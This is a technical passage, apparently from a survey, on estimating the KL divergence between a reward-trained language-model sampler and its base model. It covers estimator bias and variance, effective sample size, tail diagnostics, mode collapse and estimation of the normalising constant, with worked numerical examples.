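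Amini and colleagues also tried the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which counts each distinct response once and weights it according to its chance of appearing in the batch. It gave the same results as k1. Long responses almost never repeat, and without repeats the two formulas are nearly identical.

The low average of 6.28 is odd because k3 is supposed to be unbiased. Amini and colleagues attribute it to numerical instability in computing r. They attribute the large spread to the variance of r, which they say can be unbounded for some prompts. The extreme values come from negative reviews, which the base model often writes and the trained model hardly ever does. The problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts.

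Those rare reviews could also explain the low average without any numerical fault. The following calculation uses the published figures but does not appear in the paper. If k1 and k3 used the same continuations, the gap of 0.48 between them means that r averaged about 0.52 instead of 1. This would happen if the continuations lacked kinds of review that carry nearly half of the base model's probability. The gap is below 1 nat, the most that missing outputs can cause.

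If log-ratios follow a bell curve, half of the average of r comes from responses whose log r exceeds the KL. The frequency of these responses is about 1 in 140 at a KL of 3 nats, 1 in 8,500 at 6.76 nats and 1 in 46 million at 15 nats. With 4,000 continuations per prompt, k3 would be fairly accurate for prompts with a small divergence and close to 1 nat too low for those with a large one. Missing reviews could therefore plausibly explain an average shortfall of about half a nat, although real log-ratios need not follow a bell curve. Recomputing r at higher precision from the same log-probabilities would distinguish this explanation from rounding error, because the shortfall would disappear only if rounding had caused it.

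The paper reports 6.28 for batches of five and ten continuations as well as for one, but all three figures come from the same pool of 4,000, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The usual standard error is also unreliable here, because a sample that lacks the rare outputs can't show how much they vary. It comes to 2.54/√4,000, or 0.04, which puts the true value twelve standard errors from the estimate.

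Amini and colleagues then used the estimators during training, in a reinforcement learning method that needs the gradient of the KL penalty. Over five runs, models trained with the k1 version varied widely in both reward and KL, while the Rao–Blackwellised version gave consistent results. They also trained 18 models with each version, at penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, and examined the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both reward and KL. Rao–Blackwellised training produced 76% of the models on the front, and 95% of those with KL below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant, but they come from one small model on one task.

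Shah and colleagues show that an estimator with an unbiased value can still have a biased gradient, so it is not necessarily safe to train with.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

The exact sum needs a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives the size of modern vocabularies as 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response involves 150 million probabilities from each model.

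Most of those probabilities are close to zero, so one shortcut is to sum over only the k tokens that the sampler considers most likely. This truncated sum is biased, and the bias can be severe over a long response. Suppose that at each position the sampler puts 1% of its probability outside the top k, on tokens that it makes 20 times as likely as the base model does, and that both models give the top k tokens the same relative probabilities. The true divergence is 0.0205 nats per token, or 10.3 nats over 500 tokens. The truncated sum is −0.0095 nats per token, or −4.7 nats in total. It is negative because it omits the tokens that the sampler made more likely and keeps those that it made slightly less likely.

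Zhang and Ba remove the bias by adding one random draw. At each position they compute the top-k part exactly, then draw a single token z from the rest of the sampler's distribution and add

m·log(q(z | y_<t)/p(z | y_<t)),

where m is the sampler's total probability outside the top k. On average, this term equals the part that truncation leaves out. The estimate is unbiased for any k, and indeed for any choice of tokens to sum exactly. With k equal to zero it is k1 with freshly drawn tokens, and with k equal to the size of the vocabulary it is the Rao–Blackwellised estimator.

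Zhang and Ba prove that the variance at each position is no larger than with a single sampled token, and that a separate draw for z is at least as good as reusing the token in the response. The response token is usually in the top k, in which case it gives no information about the rest. They state the comparison of draws explicitly for one position with a given prefix. This restriction matters because, in the "ac" and "bd" example, summing over the entire vocabulary is worse than k1 for the whole response.

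Truncation alone may still be better when there are few samples, because the random draw adds noise. In a synthetic test of gradients, Zhang and Ba found that the unbiased version had a smaller error than truncation only above a certain number of samples. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. With k = 32, average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3% with the random draw and 42.2% without it.

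Those accuracies are weak evidence of how well the penalty measures distance, because a training penalty can work well even if its value is wrong. These runs also penalised divergence from a moving average of the model's own recent weights, with the expectation taken over the next-token probabilities of the moving-average model. That divergence can be low even when the model is far from the original base model.

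### Responses from an older version of the model

All of these estimators assume that the responses come from the sampler whose distance they measure. But during training, the responses often come from a slightly older version of the sampler, s, because many systems generate them in large batches while the weights keep changing.

When responses come from an old model s, averaging log(q/p) over them gives KL(s‖p) − KL(s‖q), where q is the new model and p is the base. This is not the distance from the base for either s or q. The problem is harder to notice with the k3 estimator because k3 is never negative. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that, on tokens from any source other than the model being measured, the result is still a non-negative divergence but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

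The standard correction multiplies each response's value by the importance weight q(y)/s(y). This makes k1 and the Rao–Blackwellised estimator unbiased again, and Amini and colleagues give both formulas. But the weight is a product over all the tokens, so small changes add up. If 1,000 tokens have each moved by 0.002 nats since the batch was generated, and the log-weights are normally distributed, the weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 7. Shah and colleagues warn about this variance for long responses and note that, in practice, developers use per-token weights or no weights.

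Zhang and Ba weight each token's value by the ratio of its probabilities under q and s. This corrects only the next-token divergence at a given prefix, and the prefixes still come from the older model. An exact sum over the vocabulary needs no such weight but has the same limitation. Suppose that in the two-letter example the older sampler began with "a" 90% of the time instead of half the time. The exact next-token divergences would then average 0.25 nats over its responses, although the current sampler is 0.69 nats from the base. Weighting each divergence by the probability ratio of the tokens before it gives the correct average, with less extreme weights for earlier tokens than for later ones.

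Amini and colleagues found a related problem in open-source implementations of PPO, which weight each response by q/s but keep the older model's log-ratio, log(s/p). The average is then KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖s), which is too low by KL(q‖s), the divergence of the current model from the older one that generated the responses. For a finished model, the simplest solution is to generate new responses from it.

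### Confidence intervals when prompts and responses both vary

A reported KL is usually an average over prompts with one or more responses to each, so chance enters twice. A different set of prompts would give a different answer, and so would different responses to the same prompts. Let B be the standard deviation of the true KL between prompts, W the typical standard deviation of the estimator between responses to one prompt, N the number of prompts and M the number of responses to each. If the prompts are an independent random sample, then

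(standard error)² = B²/N + W²/(N·M).

Sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the second term. In the film-review experiment, W is 3.6 nats for k1. If B were 3 nats, the standard error with 512 prompts would be 0.21 nats with one response per prompt and 0.13 nats with 4,000. Treating all two million responses as independent would give 0.003 nats and make the confidence interval about forty times too narrow.

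Averaging the responses within each prompt gives N prompt averages, and the correct standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N. This includes the variation between prompts and the variation between responses to the same prompt. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. Prompts from the same template or document are not independent, so each such group should count as one unit. Two samplers should be compared on the same prompts, with the calculation applied to the difference at each prompt, so that the variation between prompts largely cancels.

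For a fixed total number of responses, sampling more prompts with fewer responses per prompt gives a narrower interval. In the same example, 5,120 responses give a standard error of 0.07 if each answers a different prompt and 0.14 if there are ten for each of 512 prompts. Estimating the KL of individual prompts still requires repeated responses.

The ± figures in the film-review comparison show only how much the estimate would change with new responses to the same 512 prompts. That is the right measure for comparing estimators, but an interval for film reviews in general also has to include the variation between prompts.

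None of these intervals accounts for outputs missing from the sample. Their effect on k1 depends on whether the sampler or the base model gives them more probability. Suppose that a kind of response, specified in advance, doesn't appear in 4,000 responses to a prompt. With 95% confidence, the sampler produces that kind less than about 3 times in 4,000. If the base model gives it more probability than the sampler does, its absence makes k1 slightly too high. The excess is at most about 0.01 nats when the true KL is 6.76 nats, as in the film-review experiment.

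No such limit applies to outputs to which the base model assigns almost zero probability. If one response in 10,000 is a long string of nonsense with a log-ratio of 5,000 nats, these responses add 0.5 nats to the true KL, but a sample of 4,000 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. k3 has the same weakness because it includes the same log-ratio. Larger batches help. Reading the few responses with the highest log-ratios also helps, because it may reveal a milder form of the same failure.

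## Effective sample size and other checks on importance weights

A developer who has sampled responses to estimate KL(q‖p) can use them again to test the sampler against its target. With the sampler as the source of the draws, the importance weight of a response is

w(y) = p(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / q(y).

This weight is Z times π*(y)/q(y), and Z is the same for every y, so uneven weights prove a mismatch even when Z is unknown. A mismatched sampler can still have even weights if it never produces some of the target's responses, as with sampler A and response C.

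The weights in one calculation must all come from the same prompt. Suppose a sampler matches its target perfectly on two prompts, one with Z = 1 and the other with Z = 10. Pooling equal numbers of responses from each gives an effective sample size of 60% of the total, and all of the loss comes from the difference in Z.

### The formula and its link to divergence

The effective sample size (ESS) began as a measure of statistical efficiency. To estimate the target's average of a quantity h(y), such as response length, one can average h over n draws from the target. With n draws from the sampler, one has to weight each value by w/Σw, which usually gives a noisier estimate. Kong defined the ESS in 1992 as n times the variance of the direct estimate divided by the variance of the weighted one.

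Nobody can compute that ratio without already knowing the target well. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the steps from it to the formula in common use. The derivation ignores the bias of the weighted estimate and approximates its variance with a Taylor expansion. A second expansion removes h altogether, leaving

ESS ≈ n / (1 + Var_q(w)/Z²) = n·Z² / E_q[w²].

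Replacing Z and E_q[w²] with averages over the sample gives

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one response has all the weight, to n, when all n responses have equal weight. Dividing it by n gives a fraction that, for large enough batches, does not depend on batch size.

That fraction measures a divergence. If the sampler can produce everything in the target, then E_q[w] = Z and

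E_q[w²] / Z² = Σ_y π*(y)²/q(y) = 1 + χ²(π*‖q).

The chi-squared divergence χ²(π*‖q) is the variance of π*/q over the sampler's outputs. With more and more samples, therefore,

ESS/n → 1 / (1 + χ²(π*‖q)),

a limit that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) works out line by line.

The link to KL takes one more step. The quantity 1 + χ² is also the average of π*/q over outputs drawn from the target, while KL(π*‖q) is the average of its logarithm. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

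1 / (1 + χ²(π*‖q)) ≤ exp(−KL(π*‖q)),

an inequality that also appears in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020). ESS thus concerns the direction of KL that a reward curve leaves almost undetermined. Provided that the sampler covers the target and the batch is large enough, an ESS of 50% limits KL(π*‖q) to log 2, or 0.69 nats.

ESS falls quickly as the divergence grows. If log-weights are normally distributed, the two directions of KL are equal and ESS/n is exp(−2·KL), which is 37% at 0.5 nats and about 1 in 22,000 at 5 nats. *Importance Sampling* (2015) concludes more generally that the number of samples needed for accurate estimates grows linearly with χ² and exponentially with KL.

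Long responses make this worse because small errors at each token accumulate. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that a few responses can then dominate the total. Real weights can also be more uneven than a bell curve predicts. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports per-token weights between a small language model and the older version of it that generated the text. When the average log-weight reached −0.15, the measured ESS was below 50%, whereas a bell curve would have given 74%. The probabilities of a few tokens had changed a great deal, while most had barely changed.

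A low effective sample size (ESS) is usually a sound warning, and it is much easier to interpret than a high one. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the weights used to evaluate best-of-N from stored base-model responses have an ESS of 3,973 prompts at N = 1 but only about 25 at N = 256. At N = 256, the count of 3,973 stored prompts therefore greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

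### Samplers A and B

Sampler A gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.575, 0.425 and 0, and sampler B gives them 0.7645, 0.046 and 0.1895, but the two samplers look the same on a reward curve.

Sampler A's weights are 1.565 on both of the responses it produces, so its ESS is 100% at any sample size. Sampler B's weights are 1.18, 14.46 and 2.88. Their mean square is 12.25 and Z² is 4.46, so its ESS tends to 4.46/12.25, or about 36%, as the sample grows. Sampler A therefore scores higher on ESS, even though it never gives the best response and sampler B gives it 19% of the time.

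The formula explains the reversal. Suppose a sampler produces only the responses in some set S. Let π*_S be the target restricted to S and scaled up to sum to one. Every weight then contains the same factor, the target's total probability on S, which cancels when (Σw)² is divided by Σw². What remains is

ESS/n → 1 / (1 + χ²(π*_S‖q)).

ESS compares the sampler with the part of the target that it covers, and sampler A matches that part almost exactly.

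A language model can still have this problem, even though it gives every response some probability. If we change sampler A to give response C a probability of 10⁻⁶, taking the difference from the other two responses, it covers the whole target and the limit is correct: the mean square weight is about 298,000 and the true ESS is about 0.0015%. But a batch of 1,000 responses has a probability of 0.999 of containing no C, and the ESS computed from such a batch is again about 100%.

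| | Sampler A | Sampler A with C at 10⁻⁶ | Sampler B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(q‖π*), nats | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| KL(π*‖q), nats | infinite | 3.00 | 0.438 |
| ESS/n with unlimited samples | 100% | 0.0015% | 36% |
| Usual ESS/n in 1,000 samples | 100% | 100% | about 36% |

In the rare batch with one C, that response has a weight of about 546,000, and the ESS drops to 1.006 out of 1,000. The estimate of Z rises from 1.565 to about 548, while the true value is 2.111. Even this batch overstates the ESS as a fraction of the sample size, because that fraction can't fall below 0.1% with 1,000 samples. The ESS estimate becomes reliable only after several million samples.

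Elvira and colleagues object to the same lower limit because it prevents the formula from revealing weights with infinite variance. Taking more samples until the result looks stable does not solve this problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a stopping rule based on the estimated variance will, with high probability, end sampling at or before a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, even though the number of samples needed depends on the target and the sampler.

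*Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Carter, Elvira and Whitammer, 2026) notes that the variance of the estimated normalising constant Z is proportional to χ². For sampler B with 1,000 responses, the relative standard error of Z is √(1.748/1,000), or 4.2%, which is about 0.04 nats in log Z. The same calculation for sampler A gives an error close to zero, but the actual error is 0.299 nats.

### Other summaries of the same weights

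Several other diagnostics also begin with the normalised weights, w̄ = w/Σw. One is the largest normalised weight, which shows how much a single response dominates. Another is the entropy of the weights, −Σ w̄·log w̄, whose exponential is also a count of samples. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, place them in one family,

(Σ w̄^β)^(1/(1−β)).

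Setting β = 2 gives ESS. As β approaches 1, the formula becomes the exponential of the entropy, and as β goes to infinity, it becomes 1 divided by the largest normalised weight. A larger β gives the largest weights more influence, so the count can only fall. For 1,000 responses from sampler B in their expected proportions, the entropy version is 646, ESS is 364 and the largest-weight version is 146.

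The entropy version has a useful interpretation. In a large batch from a sampler that covers the target, w̄ is close to π*(y)/(n·q(y)), and substituting this gives

−Σ w̄·log w̄ ≈ log n − KL(π*‖q).

Dividing the entropy count by n therefore estimates exp(−KL(π*‖q)). For sampler B this is 0.646, and −log 0.646 matches the 0.438 nats in the table, up to rounding. If a sampler misses part of the target, the estimate again uses the divergence from the restricted target π*_S, so sampler A scores 100%.

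In their simulations, Martino and Elvira found that values of β above 2 approximated the original variance ratio better than ESS did, though they tested only two scenarios. They also warn that equal weights can occur in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when all the samples lie in one flat tail of the target. Every member of the family is at its maximum when the weights are equal, so no choice of β can detect this problem.

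ESS also ignores what the weighted samples are for. The same batch may give a good estimate of average length and a terrible one of average reward. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, use a version proposed by Owen that multiplies each weight by the size of its reward:

ESS_r = (Σ w|r|)² / Σ (w|r|)².

For sampler B this is about 19%, roughly half the ordinary figure. This number needs careful interpretation because adding a constant to every reward changes ESS_r without changing the target. For example, adding 10 raises ESS_r to 35%.

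Jeunen and colleagues used such measures in recommendation systems to widen confidence intervals when a few samples carry most of the weight. In simulations, this cut the data needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60. If the correction uses ordinary ESS, it doesn't change the interval for sampler A, whose ESS is 100%.

Developers often clip extreme weights to stabilise an estimate, but the ESS of clipped weights can be misleading. In *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, Picchini (2026) lowers the √n largest weights to the smallest value among them. Picchini notes that ESS can be much larger afterwards, and that clipping does not remove errors in the probability ratios behind the weights. In the rare batch that contains response C, this rule would reduce C's weight from 546,000 to about 1.565.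 ESS would then return to 100%, removing the only sign of trouble. Developers should therefore report the ESS of the unclipped weights.

### The evidence lower bound

Averaging log w instead of w gives the evidence lower bound, which appeared earlier as average reward divided by λ minus KL from the base:

E_q[log w] = log Z − KL(q‖π*).

The average log-weight is much more stable than the average weight. One C among 1,000 responses from the modified sampler A multiplies the average weight by 350 but raises the average log-weight by only 0.013. The tradeoff is that the bound reflects only KL(q‖π*), so it is 0.448 for both sampler A and sampler B.

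The bound can rank samplers with the same target, but converting it to a distance requires log Z. The same batch gives a sound estimate of log Z for sampler B but, as shown earlier, not for sampler A. Samples from the target would give a matching evidence upper bound, which does reflect responses the sampler misses.

### The tail index k̂

ESS is an estimate, and a few very large weights can make it unstable. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the M largest of the n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n (about 95 for 1,000 responses). The fitted shape parameter, k̂, estimates how heavy the tail of the weights is.

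When k is below 1/2, the weights have finite variance and the usual theory of standard errors applies. When k is between 1/2 and 1, the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, so an estimate of Z still converges, though more slowly as k rises. When k is 1 or above, the mean is infinite too.

Vehtari and colleagues chose a limit of 0.7 after extensive simulations, although variance alone would suggest 1/2. They found that estimates remained useful up to about 0.7 if they first smoothed the tail by replacing the M largest weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution. Above 0.7, convergence was too slow to be practical and the error estimates were unreliable.

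The current rule also depends on the number of samples. According to *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026), estimates count as reliable when

k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

The limit on the tail index is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 above about 2,200. The rule stops at 0.7 because the required sample size grows so quickly beyond it that an index of 0.9 would require ten billion samples.

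A developer interested in one quantity can compute k̂ for that quantity multiplied by the weight, as with the reward-specific ESS. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for evaluating language models, reports a similar tail index alongside the ESS fraction and the largest weight's share of the total. It helps to have all three because a batch can have an acceptable ESS while its tail is still growing.

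Two cautions apply when using k̂ with language models. First, if response length and reward are limited, there are finitely many responses and a largest possible weight, so the true variance is always finite. k̂ then describes how the weights behave over the range the sample has reached, and it can change abruptly as the sample grows. Second, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) notes that k̂ tends to rise with the number of dimensions and that a high value does not necessarily make an approximation useless. A long response has many dimensions because it involves a choice at every token.

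k̂ does not help with the modified sampler A. Its true weights are extremely uneven, but 999 batches out of 1,000 contain no sign of a tail.

### Trained samplers that lose part of the target

Sampler A is an artificial example, but training can produce the same fault. In *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport*, von Klitzing, Blessing and colleagues (2025) describe directly minimising KL(q‖π*) as prone to mode collapse, in which a sampler misses the less probable peaks of its target. Maximising reward with a KL penalty minimises the same divergence, although GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a flexible model need not collapse.

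The clearest measurements come from physics and statistics, where researchers can often compute the right answer. Midgley, Stimper and colleagues trained normalising flows to generate the shapes of a 22-atom molecule in *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap* (2022). Normalising flows are networks whose output probabilities are easy to compute. The researchers compared the distribution of two of the molecule's angles with the distribution from a long simulation.

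| Training method | ESS/n | KL of the angles from the simulation, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising KL(q‖π*) | 54% | 3.17 |
| Fitting samples from the target | 2.8% | 0.0076 |
| Midgley and colleagues' method | 92.8% | 0.0034 |

The flow with an ESS of 54% produced only some of the molecule's shapes, and Midgley and colleagues call its ESS spurious. The flow with an ESS of 2.8% was several hundred times closer to the simulation by the angle measure, so choosing between the two by ESS would have meant keeping the worse one. But the third flow had both a high ESS and good coverage, so a high ESS does not imply collapse.

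Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, examines most thoroughly how ESS can be close to 1 when a sampler misses most of the target. One target was a mixture of eight well-separated bell curves in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced only one of them missed 87% of the target but had an ESS between 0.98 and 0.996. Flows trained by minimising KL(q‖π*) reached two of the eight and missed 78% to 87% of the target, with ESS values of 0.91 to 0.97.

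Xu defines missing mass by dividing the target into regions around its peaks. If region j has probability π*_j under the target and q_j under the sampler, the missing mass is

M = Σ_j max(π*_j − q_j, 0).

Some of M may come from regions that the sampler never enters, and the rest from regions that it enters too rarely. If we treat each response in the worked example as a region, sampler A has M = 0.259, all because it never produces response C. Sampler B has M = 0.338, all because it produces responses B and C too rarely.

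Xu proves that ESS carries no information about regions of the target that the sampler has lost, even if the sampler fits the remaining regions imperfectly. Suppose the log-ratio between the sampler and the target restricted to the sampler's support is at most δ in absolute value everywhere on that support. Then all the weights lie within a factor of exp(δ) of a common value, and the ESS fraction is at least exp(−4δ). With δ = 0.01, the ESS fraction is at least 96%, whether the sampler has lost 1% of the target's probability mass or 99%.

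Comparing the sampler's average weight with an independent estimate of Z shows the lost share, which is the fraction of the target's probability in regions the sampler never reaches. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z·(1 − lost share), so one minus its ratio to Z estimates the lost share. For sampler A, this gives 1 − 1.565/2.111 = 0.259, which is the correct value. The comparison doesn't detect wrong proportions among the regions the sampler does reach. For sampler B, whose average weight is 2.111, it gives zero even though the proportions are wrong.

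Xu confirmed this with constructed samplers. On a target with 32 peaks, a sampler that visited them all equally often misplaced 64% of the target's probability. The two normalising constants differed by less than 1%, while ESS fell to 14%. ESS was less sensitive on the eight-peak mixture, where the same construction misplaced 18% of the probability and ESS was still 84%.

When the sampler does cover the target, the large-sample ESS limits the missing mass. M is at most half the average of |π*/q − 1| over the sampler's outputs, and that average is at most the square root of χ², so

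M ≤ ½·√(n/ESS − 1).

An ESS of 0.99 would then mean that at most 5% of the target is missing. Xu's sampler was missing 87%. The whole discrepancy comes from the failure of coverage, which can't be checked from the weights.

### Searching the target for missing regions

As a remedy, Xu proposes examining the target itself. Xu argues that detecting a missing region takes only one point inside it and an estimate of its size, whereas correcting the sampler requires retraining.

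The check runs an optimiser from many scattered points, each run climbing to a peak of p·exp(r/λ), or of whatever unnormalised target the sampler has. It then treats each peak as a bell curve and estimates the probability around it from its height and its curvature, which is given by the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Finally, it draws outputs from the sampler, assigns each to its nearest peak, and adds up the shortfalls as in the formula for M.

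The check uses only the relative sizes of the peaks, so it does not need Z. If the bell-curve approximation is wrong by the same factor at every peak, the error cancels. The check also does not need the sampler's output probabilities, so it can be used when they are unavailable.

On three test targets, the check took 2.7% as much computation as training the sampler. Its average error in M was about 0.001 on two targets and 0.018 on the third, an eight-peak mixture. Using more starting points on that mixture raised the computation to 10.4% of training and reduced the error to 0.0001. The best competing estimates of Z took between 70% and 282% as much computation as training, with errors from 0.008 to 0.11. These targets were favourable, with at most 32 peaks and 16 dimensions. In a separate test, the check's running time rose to 18.7% of training time at 128 dimensions, and Xu extrapolates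 that it would equal training time at about 700 dimensions.

The check can also miss peaks. Xu therefore repeats the search with a quarter as many starting points and compares the results. He distrusts the estimate if the full search finds at least 10% more peaks or 10% more total weight, or if too much of the weight lies in peaks that only one run reached. This test passed 16 of 60 configurations, and 15 of those had errors below 0.01. But with 32 starting points, the full and smaller searches sometimes found the same four of eight peaks, so the total weight did not grow even though the estimate was wrong by 0.29. Both the search and the test can miss a peak that each run has less than a 1/R chance of reaching, where R is the number of runs.

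The method had no useful temperature range on a cluster of 13 atoms. At low temperatures, one arrangement held practically all the probability, so a sampler had no other significant arrangements to miss. At high temperatures, a search from 500 starting points captured only 3% to 4% of the probability. The arrangements that held the most probability were broad and shallow, and the optimiser did not reach them easily.

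A search can find missing regions, but Xu also proves that no method of this kind can certify complete coverage. For any procedure that evaluates the target and its derivatives at finitely many points, to finite precision, one could add a bump far from all those points that holds nearly all of the probability without visibly changing any measurement. The procedure would return the same answer with and without the bump.

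### What carries over to language models

The results about ESS and normalising constants are algebraic, so they apply equally to text. However, a language model sampled without truncation gives every response a nonzero probability, so by Xu's definitions it has no lost regions, only regions it enters too rarely. With unlimited samples, both its ESS and its estimate of Z would be correct.

In a finite batch, a region that the sampler rarely reaches can look the same as one it never reaches. Xu makes a similar point about the continuous samplers, that with 40,000 draws, a region that receives one output in 100,000 is hard to distinguish from an empty one. For text, a batch of n responses will reliably include a kind of response only if the sampler's probability on it is large compared with 1/n. The modified sampler A covers the target in principle, but in 1,000 responses its weights are almost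 always the same as those of a sampler that never gives response C. Decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens reduce the probability of some responses to exactly zero.

Comparing normalising constants can therefore still detect the problem in the modified sampler A, although in theory the comparison should show no discrepancy for a sampler with full coverage, because its average weight has the right expected value. A batch of 1,000 from this sampler usually gives 1.565, so a developer with an independent estimate near 2.111 could detect the missing 26%, as with the original sampler A. The developer can get such an estimate from weights on base-model outputs, provided that those outputs include the missing responses.

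The mode search does not carry over to text. Xu notes that discrete samplers have no Hessian, so a developer can't use curvature to calculate the probability around a peak. Text also has no obvious regions. A developer could group responses by final answer or by strategy, but would then need another way to find each group's share of the target, and the total would depend on the grouping.

A developer can still do a weaker form of the search, because the weight formula works for any response, including one that the sampler did not write. The developer can take responses from the base model, an earlier checkpoint or a person, and compute p·exp(r/λ)/q for each. In the modified sampler A, response C has a weight of 546,000, while every response in the usual batch has a weight of 1.565. Such a gap proves that the sampler greatly underproduces that response. It does not show how much of the target's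 probability lies on similar responses, since any single long response has a negligible share.

A certificate is still impossible in practice, though for a slightly different reason. If rewards cannot exceed r_max, unexamined responses contribute at most their total base probability times exp(r_max/λ) to Z. In the worked example, examining A and B leaves a base probability of 0.01 and a contribution of at most 0.546, so C has at most 26% of the target's probability. That bound is informative because A and B cover 99% of the base model's output. The bound on the unexamined responses' share of the target is never lower than their share of the base model's output, which is almost 100% for long responses, however many the developer has read.

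## Estimating the normalising constant and the frontier from base-model outputs

An estimate of Z from base-model outputs does not depend on which responses the aligned sampler misses. But a batch of outputs may contain none of the responses that contribute most to Z, in which case the estimate is too low.

### The average of exp(r/λ)

When the draws come from the base model, p cancels from the importance weight and leaves w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ). The estimate of the normalising constant is the average weight over n base outputs:

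Ẑ = (1/n)·Σ exp(r(y_i)/λ).

Z is defined as the mean of exp(r/λ) under the base model, so the sample mean Ẑ over base-model outputs is an unbiased estimate. Computing Ẑ requires only the rewards of those outputs, so it also works when the base model's output probabilities are hidden. The same batch of outputs for a prompt can be reused for every sampler and every λ.

The draws must come from the same base model that defines the target. Many systems generate text with top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. Ẑ then estimates the normalising constant of a truncated model. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turn truncation off for this reason in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*.

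*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula that does not estimate Z. The formula multiplies each exp(r/λ) by the response's base probability before averaging over a training batch. Base outputs already appear in proportion to their base probability, so the extra factor counts that probability twice. In the worked example, the average of this product over base outputs is 0.875, while Z is 2.111.

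### Why log Ẑ is too low on average

The identity for the amortisation error includes log Z, and log Ẑ is a biased estimate of it. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of Z lowers log Ẑ by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The average of log Ẑ is therefore at most log Z (Jensen's inequality), and the amortisation error computed from log Ẑ is too small by the difference, on average.

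With a batch of one base output, log Ẑ equals r/λ. Its average is below log Z by exactly KL(p‖π*), which is 0.527 nats in the worked example. This gap shrinks as the batch grows.

| Base outputs | Chance that C is missing | Average log Ẑ | Average shortfall, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.220 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.543 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.714 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.744 | 0.003 |

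A small average shortfall can hide large errors in individual batches. In a batch of 100 without C, Ẑ tends to fall near 1.58, as noted earlier, so log Ẑ is about 0.458. The computed distance of sampler A from its target is then

0.458 − 0.850 + 0.402 = 0.010,

when the true distance is 0.299. Training would seem to have succeeded almost perfectly.

Averaging over prompts reduces the scatter but not the bias. With 100 base outputs for one prompt, log Ẑ has a standard deviation of about 0.25. Averaging over 500 such prompts reduces this to 0.011, which is smaller than the bias of 0.033.

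A standard correction adds s²/(2n·Ẑ²) to log Ẑ, where s² is the sample variance of the weights. With the true variance and the true Z, the correction at n = 100 is 0.035, which is about right. But in a batch without C, the sample variance is far too small, so the correction adds only 0.007 to an estimate that is 0.289 too low.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the average shortfall is at most Var(w)/(2n·a²), where a is the smallest possible weight. Their method trains a language model so that the log-probability of each response matches log p + r/λ − log Ẑ. They estimate log Ẑ in advance from 24 base responses per maths problem and keep it fixed, so any error in it carries into the training target. In their main runs, λ is 0.2, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one that the checker can parse.

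If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time and all its wrong answers are parseable, there is a 79% chance that none of the 24 responses is correct. When none is correct, log Ẑ is 0.50 but log Z is 1.14, so the method trains the model towards probabilities that are all 1.9 times too large.

Cheng and colleagues varied only the number of base responses used to compute Ẑ. With 32 responses instead of 8, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.4% to 45.3%.

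Ẑ rarely overestimates Z by a large factor. It is never negative and its mean is Z, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20·Z at most 5% of the time. Subtracting log 20, or about 3, from log Ẑ therefore gives a 95% lower confidence limit for log Z, whatever the distribution of rewards. There is no matching upper limit without further assumptions. Base outputs can therefore show that a sampler is at least several nats from its target, but not, by themselves, that it is close.

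### Estimating the frontier before training

The same batch also gives an estimate of the reward–KL frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a team at Apple, note that their formula for the reward gain, λ times the sum of the two KL divergences between base and target, is hard to use because it involves averages over the target. They therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base model:

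E_π*[r] − E_p[r] = Cov_p(r, exp(r/λ)/Z).

For any quantity h that depends on the response, the average under the target is E_p[h·exp(r/λ)]/Z. The factor exp(r/λ)/Z averages 1 under the base, so subtracting E_p[h] leaves the covariance of h with that factor under the base. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), published a few months earlier, contains the same identity. Setting h = r gives the formula above, and setting h to a second reward predicts how a target built from r would score on the second reward.

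In the worked example the covariance is 0.722, which matches the gain calculated earlier from the two divergences.

To turn this into estimators, divide each weight by the total to get w̄_i = w_i/Σw. The estimated gain in reward is

Σ w̄_i·r_i − (1/n)·Σ r_i,

and the estimate of KL(π*‖p), written D̂ below, is

D̂ = (1/λ)·Σ w̄_i·r_i − log Ẑ.

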